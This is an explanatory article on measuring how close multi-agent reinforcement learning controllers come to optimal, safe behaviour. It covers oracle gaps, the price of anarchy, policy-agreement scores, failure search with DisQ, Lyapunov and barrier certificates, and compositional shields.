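Bhustali and colleagues prove that VDN, which adds up separate values for each agent's action, makes this mistake if it weights all four outcomes equally. Their argument that QMIX can't represent the best choice in the parallel system goes too far. QMIX can't reproduce all four costs, but it could still rank "repair only component 1" highest while getting some of the other values wrong.

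In the full problem, some controllers wasted money by repairing or starting interventions too often, and others by letting the risk of failure grow. The gap also increased with redundancy in systems with two or three components and in tests with no charge for starting an intervention, one of which also halved the failure penalty.

### Percentages and "oracles" that are easy to misread

*Collaborative Task and Path Planning for Heterogeneous Robotic Teams using Multi-Agent PPO* (Rubio, Richter and colleagues, 2026) compares its results with an exact optimum. Three simulated robots with different skills must handle five to seven targets on a 32-by-32 grid, and some targets need two skills at once. An exhaustive search found the fastest plan and, separately, the plan with the fewest movements. Rubio and colleagues averaged the results over 100 random layouts.

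| Targets | Layouts completed | Score for time | Score for movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99% | 86% | 92% |
| 6 | 95% | 81% | 91% |
| 7 | 91% | 73% | 84% |

Rubio and colleagues divide the number of steps a team has left before a 128-step limit by the number the fastest plan would leave. If the fastest plan takes 28 steps, it leaves 100. A team that scores 86% leaves 86, so it takes 42 steps, which is 50% longer than necessary, not 14%. With a limit of 256 steps, the same 42 steps would score 94%. The time taken divided by the shortest possible time would not depend on the limit.

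Some of the shortfall may also be unavoidable. The fastest plan may require more movement than the minimum, so one controller may be unable to score 100% on both measures.

A reference with an impressive name can be weaker than it sounds. Pant and Yu (2026), in *Coopetition-Gym v1*, provide 20 games in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. They compare learned policies with "oracles", which are references calculated from each game's rules:

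oracle gap = (return of the algorithm − return of the oracle) / |return of the oracle|

A positive value means the algorithm did better than the oracle. Pant and Yu list one oracle as an upper bound in five games about collective effort, but a learning algorithm called ISAC beat it in every run, with average margins ranging from 0.62% to 1.29%.

This oracle is the best return from repeating one fixed action throughout the game. ISAC beat it by changing its actions over time, so the oracle is not a true upper bound. The result shows that adapting helps, but the best adaptive policy's return might be 2% or 50% higher than the oracle. We need to check which policies a reference covers before treating it as a limit.

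Some of the other oracles in *Coopetition-Gym* are based on Nash equilibria. A positive gap over one of these shows only that the players did better than they would have by each acting selfishly, and their result may still be far from the best joint result.

### The price of anarchy

When agents pursue their own returns, their combined result can fall short of the best possible one even if every agent has learned perfectly. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* describes two ways to measure this gap. The price of anarchy is the total cost at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. The price of stability uses the best equilibrium instead.

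The standard example comes from the economist Pigou. Many drivers travel between two towns by one of two roads. The wide road always takes one hour. The narrow road takes x hours if a fraction x of the drivers use it. The narrow road is never slower than the wide one, so at equilibrium everyone takes it and the average journey lasts one hour.

A planner would minimise the average time:

C(x) = x · x + (1 − x) · 1 = x² − x + 1

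The average travel time reaches its minimum of 45 minutes at x = 1/2, where half the drivers take an hour and half take 30 minutes. The price of anarchy is therefore 1 / 0.75 = 4/3.

If self-interested agents trained on this problem end up with a cost 33% above the planner's, they have learned exactly what their rewards encourage, and a better training algorithm won't help, but a toll would. If drivers on the narrow road also pay a charge worth x hours, that road costs them 2x in total. They use it until 2x = 1, which gives the planner's split. A gap larger than the price of anarchy shows that the agents have not reached an equilibrium, though they can also fall short of one when the gap is smaller.

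In a team with one shared reward, however, the best joint policy is itself an equilibrium, so the price of stability is 1. The team may still settle at a worse equilibrium, as in the game with payoffs 2 and 1, but changing the reward is not the only way to close the gap.

Sometimes we can limit the price of anarchy without finding an equilibrium at all. Let x be the share of drivers on the narrow road at equilibrium and x* the planner's share. No driver can gain by switching, so at the current travel times the planner's split would be no faster:

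C(x) ≤ x* · x + (1 − x*)

Since (x* − x/2)² can't be negative, x* · x is at most x*² + x²/4. Substituting this gives

C(x) ≤ C(x*) + x²/4 ≤ C(x*) + C(x)/4

and so C(x) is at most 4/3 of C(x*). The same limit holds for every road network in which each road's travel time rises in a straight line with traffic and each driver is a negligible part of it. It also covers the average outcome over time of agents whose regret per round shrinks to zero, even if their policies never settle. The general theorem behind it applies to games with a single round, and extending it to tasks with many steps is an open problem.

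### Comparing decisions instead of returns

Han and colleagues proposed a different kind of comparison in August 2026. They look at how closely a controller's choices in each situation agree with those of a planning program. They tested this on simulated self-driving vehicles that share a 250-metre stretch of four-lane road with human drivers. The calculation has four steps:

1. **Estimate the value of each joint action.** In traffic state s, a tree search simulates many possible continuations, concentrating on the promising ones, and estimates the value Q(s, a) of each joint action a.
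2. **Turn the values into a reference policy.** A softmax formula gives better actions a higher probability: π_ref(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/κ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/κ), where the sum runs over all joint actions b. The temperature κ controls how strongly the reference favours the best action.
3. **Measure the disagreement.** The forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is D(s) = Σ_a π_ref(a | s) ln[π_ref(a | s) / π(a | s)]. It becomes large if the controller π almost never takes an action that the reference often takes.
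4. **Convert it to a score.** The score is M(s) = exp(−D(s)). It is 1 if the two policies are identical and approaches 0 as they diverge.

Han and colleagues also calculate separate scores for lane changes and speed, using each vehicle's own action probabilities. They apply these scores to five ways of encouraging exploration during training.

| Exploration method | Lane-change score | Speed score |
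|---|---|---|
| CDS | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| MASER | 0.55 | 0.81 |
| SI2E | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| SPIE | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| TPE (Han and colleagues' own method) | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The separate scores can help a designer find the source of a problem, which a success rate can't do. SI2E was closer to the reference on lane changes than on speed, while SPIE was closer on speed. When Han and colleagues gave too much weight to one of TPE's training bonuses, vehicles slowed down or stopped to make their behaviour easier to predict, and the speed score fell.

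The score has serious weaknesses as a measure of optimality, though. Its reference is only approximate. Tree search approaches the true values if it runs for long enough, but Han and colleagues used only 1,200 simulations. Four vehicles, each with three lane options and three speed options, have 6,561 joint actions, so the search couldn't try them all.

The reference also has the same faults as the reward, because the tree search tries to maximise the same reward as the learning agents. If that reward gives too little weight to safety, an unsafe controller can get a perfect score. Han and colleagues present their score as a way to avoid relying on rewards, but it only compares two attempts to maximise the same reward.

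The score can even penalise good coordination. Suppose two vehicles meet where the road narrows. Either can go first with equally good results, but the result is bad if both go or both wait. The reference gives each good outcome a probability of one half and the bad ones a probability near zero.

| Controller | Chance of a good outcome | Joint score | Speed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle A goes and B waits, each 99% reliably | 98% | 0.02 | 0.20 |
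| Each vehicle tosses a coin | 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The coin-tossers get a far better joint score although they fail half the time. Their speed score is perfect because it is computed for each vehicle separately, and each one goes half the time, as in the reference. Han and colleagues chose the softmax to avoid penalizing good alternatives, but a controller that consistently picks one of them still loses most of its score.

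The score also depends heavily on the temperature, κ. Suppose two actions are worth 10 and 9, and a controller picks the better one 95% of the time. It scores 0.95 with κ = 0.1, 0.77 with κ = 1 and 0.47 with κ = 10. With κ = 10, choosing at random scores 0.999. Han and colleagues do not report the temperature they used, so it is hard to tell how difficult their scores are to achieve.

The paper's own results give a reason for doubt. TPE's joint score stayed above 0.91 throughout a test episode, yet it matched the best joint action in the reference only 15.73% of the time. A score that high is impossible if the reference gives one joint action more than about 72% of the probability and the controller ranks another highest. So in most states the reference can't have concentrated its probability on a single joint action, and TPE scored well largely by spreading probability across joint actions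 much as the reference did.

The joint match rate can be low even when the vehicles drive well, because every vehicle has to match the reference at once and the alternatives may be equally good. Single vehicles matched the reference 69.49% of the time. If five vehicles did so independently, all five would match about 16% of the time. The observed joint match rate of 15.73% therefore doesn't require any coordination, although Han and colleagues take it as confirmation that TPE combines the vehicles' decisions into a joint strategy. The rate is still higher than the 6.74% for a controller trained without TPE.

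The tree search could be put to better use. For a controller π and the best central controller π*, a standard identity gives

J(π*) − J(π) = E[ Σ γ^t ( max_a Q*(s_t, a) − Q*(s_t, a_t) ) ]

where Q* is the true value of a joint action followed by the best possible play, and the average is over the states and actions that π produces. Each term is the return lost by one decision. A controller that always picks the same one of two equally good actions loses nothing, while the coin-tossers pay for every failure. With values from a tree search, the result is an estimate and not a guarantee, but it is at least in the same units as the return.

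### Guarantees for problems too large to solve

Even when nobody can calculate the best return, it may be possible to prove that a planning method always achieves a certain fraction of it, but the proof needs assumptions about the reward. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Trajectory Rewards* (Zolfimoselo, Geroliminis and Kamgarpour, 2026) assumes diminishing returns, or submodularity. In its example, a fleet of drones monitors traffic. Another visit to a road never reduces the total reward, but it adds less if a drone has visited recently or another drone is watching the same road.

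The method plans the drones one at a time. The first gets the best route for a single drone, the second gets the route that adds the most reward to the first, and so on. If each route is easy to plan, a short argument shows why the total reward can't fall too far below the best possible. Let G be the total reward of the chosen routes and G* the reward of the best possible set. Suppose we add the best set's routes to the chosen ones.

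- Each added route contributes at most what it would have contributed when the method was planning that drone, because returns diminish.
- That is at most what the chosen route contributed, because the method picked the best one available.
- All the added routes together therefore contribute at most G.

The combined set earns at most 2G and at least G*, so G is at least half of G*.

Planning each route is not easy in practice, because the value of a visit depends on the drone's earlier visits. Zolfimoselo and colleagues therefore let each drone remember only its last m positions. They define c_m as the largest fraction by which visits more than m steps ago can reduce the value of a visit now. For two or more drones, the method achieves at least

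(1 − c_m) / (2 − c_m)

of the best possible return, apart from an error that shrinks as the planner simulates more routes. The comparison is with the best controller that knows every drone's full history.

In the traffic example, the value of visiting a road recovers at a rate β, and c_m = e^(−β(m+1)). With β = 0.4 and a memory of three steps, c_m is about 0.20 and the guarantee is 44%. With no memory, it is only 25%. A longer memory moves the guarantee closer to 50% but makes the calculation much slower.

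This guarantee also gives an upper bound on the reward of any other controller. If the method earns 100 with a guarantee of 44%, no controller can earn more than about 225. A reinforcement learning team that earns 106 on the same problem is therefore at most 53% below the best possible reward.

The actual gap is probably much smaller. Zolfimoselo and colleagues compared their method with SUBPO, a policy-gradient method, on a 20-by-20 road grid. With 20 times as much computing time, SUBPO earned up to 6% more than their method in fleets of up to 15 drones, so their method was at least that far from the best possible result in some cases. With 30 drones, SUBPO earned less than their method.

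The assumptions also exclude many multi-agent tasks. The planner has to know how each drone moves, and the drones can't affect one another's movements, which rules out robots that block each other in a corridor. If roads never regain their value after a visit, c_m is 1 and the guarantee falls to zero. Without some limit on how far returns can diminish, no efficient method can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best return under standard assumptions, even for a single drone.

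## Searching for failures and proving properties

A controller can come close to the best possible return and still fail badly from a few starting positions. Suppose two of the landmark robots block each other in one starting layout out of 200, which lowers the return from −110 to −210. The average falls only to −110.5, a change too small to notice on a reward curve. An experimenter who runs 100 test episodes has a 61% chance of never seeing the failure.

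### How much a clean test record supports

As in the earlier test against a known maximum return, n independent episodes without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate p is at most about 3/n. At that rate, a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 is −ln 0.05, rounded. After 300 clean episodes, the experimenter can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. That may not be good enough for a warehouse that runs 1,000 episodes a day, which could still have up to ten failures a day. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes three million clean episodes. A single failure in 300 episodes raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

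The episodes have to be independent. If a controller makes no random choices and the experimenter runs it 30 times from each of ten fixed layouts, the 300 episodes amount to ten trials, and the failure rate could be as high as 26%.

The limit also applies only to the starting conditions used in the test. Suppose the test places robots at random, but in the warehouse they all start from charging docks in one corner. If one random layout in 1,000 looks like that, 300 episodes have only a 26% chance of including one. A controller that always fails from the docks would probably pass the test.

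### Testing where the agents disagree

Most episodes in random tests start from positions that the controller handles well. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, November 2026) proposes DisQ (for "disagreeing Q-values"), a way to pick starting positions that seem more likely to lead to failure. DisQ compares Q-learning agents' estimates of the returns from their actions. Agents that share a reward should have similar estimates in the same situation. If one agent's estimate is 100 and another's is 20, at least one of them may be based on a wrong prediction of what the team will do.

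Let Q_i^max(s) be agent i's estimate for its best action in starting state s. The total disagreement is the sum over all pairs of agents:

D(s) = Σ_{i<j} |Q_i^max(s) − Q_j^max(s)|

If three agents expect −40, −44 and −50, then D = 4 + 10 + 6 = 20. DisQ runs an episode only if D(s) exceeds a threshold λ, which the experimenter sets so that about one in ten random starting states qualifies. Calculating D(s) requires no simulation, so rejecting a starting state takes almost no computation.

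Gross and colleagues tested DisQ in four environments:

- *Simple Spread*, with two to six robots.
- *Speaker Listener*, in which one agent can send messages but not move, and the other has to find the right landmark.
- *Coin Collector*, in which two agents gather coins on a grid.
- *Knight Wizard Zombies*, in which a knight fights zombies and a wizard heals the knight.

They compared random starting states with a genetic search, which repeatedly combines and alters the starting positions that led to the lowest returns. They then added DisQ to both. An episode counted as a failure if its return fell within about the lowest 5% of returns from random starts with the same controller. For some of the tests, the table gives the share of executed episodes that failed. The agents either shared one neural network or had separate ones.

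| Test | Random | Random with DisQ | Genetic | Genetic with DisQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Speaker Listener*, separate networks | 5.0% | 11.4% | 10.8% | 22.7% |
| *Simple Spread*, 2 robots, separate networks | 5.0% | 8.5% | 15.0% | 20.3% |
| *Simple Spread*, 3 robots, separate networks | 5.0% | 8.4% | 13.0% | 11.7% |
| *Simple Spread*, 3 robots, shared network | 5.0% | 3.4% | 20.7% | 5.9% |
| *Coin Collector*, shared network | 8.6% | 13.2% | 15.3% | 25.0% |
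| *Knight Wizard Zombies*, separate networks | 5.9% | 5.9% | 6.4% | 5.5% |

DisQ raised the failure rate in 12 of the 16 combinations of environment, team size and network type with random testing, but in only eight with genetic search. Gross and colleagues conclude that DisQ improves both methods in most settings, but this is true only for random testing.

DisQ also ran far fewer episodes, so it found fewer failures in total. In *Speaker Listener* with separate networks, genetic search found 2,691 failures in 25,000 episodes, while genetic search with DisQ found 1,008 in 4,444. DisQ is therefore most useful when episodes take a lot of time or compute to run.

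The *Coin Collector* result shows how an average can hide failures. Episodes tested with genetic search and DisQ had an average return of 27.6, higher than the 21.4 from random starts, even though the failure rate nearly tripled.

### What the search can miss

DisQ needs a separate value estimate from each agent, so it doesn't work with MAPPO in its usual form, where all agents share one critic. The tester also needs access to those estimates, which the supplier of a finished product may not provide. The estimates have to be good, too. With some partly trained controllers, DisQ picked fewer failures than random testing did.

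DisQ looks only at the starting state. In two-robot *Simple Spread* with separate networks, the disagreement exceeded the threshold at the start in 22% of failures, only later in 59%, and never in 18%. With a shared network, it never exceeded the threshold in 74% of failures. Agents can agree and still perform badly. In the climbing game, two agents that have settled on the safe action both expect a return of 5 per round, so DisQ would not detect a problem.

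The definition of failure is also a problem because it counts the roughly 5% of random episodes with the lowest returns as failures, however good the controller is. A low return may only mean that the landmarks were far away. Gross and colleagues acknowledge that the measure can't separate poor coordination from one agent's poor play, and that it misses any harm the reward leaves out. But in two-robot *Simple Spread* with separate networks, they found collisions in 48% of failures and 22% of other episodes, so many of the failures probably do involve poor coordination. An experimenter can check a suspicious episode by running a good planner from the same starting position. If the planner does much better, the controller made an avoidable mistake.

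The experimenter needs a targeted search to find out how the controller fails, and random episodes to estimate how often it fails. The search deliberately chose difficult starting positions, so the 22.7% in the table is not the failure rate a user should expect. For the same reason, the 3/n rule doesn't apply to the episodes in which the search found no failure.

### What a Lyapunov function proves

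No finite number of episodes can show that a controller never fails; that requires a proof about every state. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes such a proof as combining a rule that lists sufficient conditions for a property with a function, called a certificate, that meets them. The conclusion holds for the mathematical model of the system, but may not hold for the real system if the model is inaccurate.

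The best-known certificate is the Lyapunov function, which proves that a system approaches a target. It works like a measure of height in a valley with the target at the bottom. Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025), in *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*, use an example in which x is the distance from the target and u is the controller's action:

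x_{t+1} = 2x_t + u_t

If the controller does nothing, the distance doubles at every step. Suppose it chooses u = −1.5x, so that x_{t+1} = 0.5x_t. The function V(x) = x² then meets all the conditions:

1. V is zero at the target, since 0² = 0.
2. V is positive everywhere else.
3. V falls at every step, because (0.5x)² = 0.25x² is less than x² unless x is already 0.

The system therefore approaches the target from any starting point, and in this case its distance from the target halves at every step.

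None of these conditions involves the cost of getting there. In Long and colleagues' example, the cost of each step is x² + u². The table compares four controllers of the form u = −kx, with the state starting at x = 1.

| k | Distance is multiplied at each step by | Total cost | Total cost with a discount factor of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 1.38 | infinite | 2.24 (lowest possible) |
| 1.1 | 0.9 | 11.6 | 2.64 |
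| 1.62 | 0.38 | 4.24 (lowest possible) | 3.73 |
| 2 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

V = x² is a valid Lyapunov function for the last three controllers, although the objective to be minimized is nearly three times as large for one of them as for another. Even the controller that reaches the target in a single step doesn't have the lowest value. The spiral path from earlier also has a Lyapunov function, the robot's distance from its target. This distance falls by 0.5 m every second, which proves that the robot will arrive but not that it takes a sensible route.

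Optimality doesn't prove stability either. With a discount factor of 0.2, the optimal controller has k = 0.62 and lets the distance to the target grow by 38% at every step. Later costs get so little weight that preventing them doesn't justify a higher immediate cost. In this example, the optimal controller approaches the target only if the discount factor is above 1/3.

Failing to find a certificate doesn't show that a system is unstable. Long and colleagues report that a standard method for building a Lyapunov function works here only for discount factors above 0.81. They relax the third condition so that V can rise briefly as long as a weighted average over several steps falls. With two steps, the method works for discount factors down to 0.62.

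### Proved everywhere, or checked on samples?

For a complicated system, nobody may be able to write down a suitable V by hand, so researchers train a neural network to represent it. In December 2025, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *MSACL*, did this for single agents. They aimed for a guaranteed rate, which requires stronger conditions:

a|x|² ≤ V(x) ≤ b|x|² and V(x_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − c)V(x_t)

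Applying the second condition t times gives V(x_t) ≤ (1 − c)^t V(x_0). Combining this with the limits on V gives

|x_t| ≤ √(b/a) · (1 − c)^{t/2} · |x_0|

They used a = 1, b = 2 and c = 0.15. If the conditions held everywhere, the distance would be at most 1% of its starting value after 61 steps.

But the conditions may not hold everywhere, because the training process penalises violations only in recorded sequences of steps and doesn't check the states in between. Zhang, Xing and colleagues acknowledge that their method provides no formal guarantee. They selected the best controller from five training runs and tested it from 100 starting states. In a pendulum task, two of the 100 attempts never came close to the target, so the learned function can't have been a valid certificate for all the starting states. The method still did clearly better than the standard algorithm it builds on, which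 failed in 26 of the 100. In four of the six tasks every attempt succeeded, but by the 3/n rule, 100 successes are consistent with a failure rate of 3%.

A network verifier can prove that such a candidate is valid. It checks a condition for every state in a region at once, usually by calculating limits on what the network can output. If the check fails, the verifier may produce a counterexample, which the researchers add to the training data before trying again. *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025) makes the same distinction between training that meets the conditions empirically and formal verification. Verification is slow for large networks. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) speeds it up by checking simpler conditions that imply the exact ones, but a valid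 certificate may fail the simpler check.

### Certificates for teams

A single Lyapunov function for a whole team has to take every agent's state as input, which soon makes it too large to train and verify. Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026), in *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, give each agent its own function V_i and limit how much its neighbours can disturb it. For two robots, the conditions might be

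dV_1/dt ≤ −2V_1 + V_2
dV_2/dt ≤ V_1 − 2V_2

Adding the two lines shows that V_1 + V_2 shrinks at a rate of at least 100% per unit of time, so both robots reach their targets. V_1 can still rise for a while if V_2 is more than twice as large, so a robot that has nearly arrived can back away to let the other through. If each robot disturbed the other three times as strongly, the sum could grow and the guarantee would be lost. For larger teams, Zhou and colleagues put these numbers in a matrix and require all its eigenvalues to have negative real parts.

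Safety needs a different certificate, called a barrier function. This is a function h that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. If two robots must stay at least 1 m apart, h can be the distance between them minus 1. Suppose the controller guarantees that

dh/dt ≥ −h

Then h can shrink towards zero but never become negative, so robots that start far enough apart stay that way. Two robots that never move also meet this condition.

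Zhou and colleagues require both kinds of certificate, so that every agent reaches its goal without a collision. They start with a controller from reinforcement learning or imitation, then use counterexamples from a verifier to change it as little as possible to meet the conditions. Their check allows for errors in the model. In simulations of robot teams and lines of vehicles, the certified controllers still performed well. Because the method stays close to the original controller, an inefficient controller is likely to stay inefficient after certification.

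Other recent work extends these proofs to more realistic conditions. *Neural Vector Lyapunov-Razumikhin Certificates for Delayed Interconnected Systems* (2026) covers agents that react to one another after a delay. *Distributed Predictive Control Barrier Functions* (Ohnemus, Didier and colleagues, 2026) covers teams that agents can join or leave. A newcomer may make the team briefly unsafe, but the method ensures that the team recovers. It was tested on a line of miniature race cars.

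### Shields

Another way to guarantee safety is to block dangerous actions. A shield is a rule that specifies which actions are safe in each state, and the agent chooses only from those. The agent is then safe during and after training, whatever it has learned.

Computing a shield takes exponentially more work as the number of variables grows, so a shield for a whole team is rarely practical. In *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) compute a separate shield for each agent. Their main example is a line of ten cars, nine of which are learning agents. Each agent has to stay less than 200 m behind the car in front without hitting it.

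A car can't guarantee this alone, because the car behind might run into it and leave it stranded. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let each car's shield assume that the car behind will not hit it, which that car's own shield ensures. The argument isn't circular, because the rearmost car has nothing behind it and needs no such assumption. They prove that the whole line is safe if every shield enforces its guarantee under these assumptions and the shields always leave the team at least one joint action.

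Computing one car's shield took 6.5 seconds, and all nine agents could use a copy of it. Brorholt and colleagues also tried to compute a joint shield for a line of only three cars, but stopped after 12 hours, when the calculation was less than 3% complete.

They also use the shields to simplify learning. Once the car behind can no longer cause a crash, each car depends only on the cars ahead, so the agents can learn one at a time. Each minimises its own cost, given the policies of those that have already learned. Brorholt and colleagues prove that the result is Pareto optimal, meaning that no agent's cost can fall without another's rising. The theorem has three conditions:

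- No agent depends, directly or indirectly, on one that depends on it.
- Every agent's training finds the policy with the lowest cost for that agent.
- That policy is unique.

The proof starts with the first agent, whose cost depends only on its own policy, so any change to that policy makes the agent worse off. If the first agent's policy stays the same, any change to the second agent's policy makes the second agent worse off. The same argument applies to each later agent in turn.

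Brorholt and colleagues state that the policies are "not globally optimal", because each agent ignores its effect on the others. Suppose the first agent chooses between plan A, which costs it 1 and the second agent 10, and plan B, which costs it 2 and the second agent 3. It chooses A, for a total of 11, although the total under B would be 5. A is still Pareto optimal, because switching to B would make the first agent worse off. The theorem requires a unique best policy because, if both plans cost the first agent 1, it might still choose A, and the result would not be Pareto optimal.

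In the car example, the cost is the sum of the distances between cars, so it is lower when the cars drive closer together. The shielded agents reached a cost of 26,435, an average gap of about 29 m. Random driving had a cost of 71,871, though with the shields in place it would be just as safe as the trained agents. The best unshielded MAPPO controller had a cost of 16,854, but its cars drove so close together that they risked crashing, so choosing a controller by cost alone would have meant choosing the dangerous one.

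Shielding doesn't always raise the cost. In a simulated chemical plant with ten production units, the shielded agents reached a cost of 172, compared with 291 for the best unshielded MAPPO controller. The shields and the one-at-a-time training probably helped by making each agent's learning problem much smaller.

In the car example, the shielded agents' cost was 57% higher than that of the best MAPPO controller. Some of this difference may be unavoidable for any safe controller. The rest may come from shields stricter than necessary, or from agents that ignore their effect on the cars behind. Separating these causes would require calculating the lowest cost that any safe controller can achieve.
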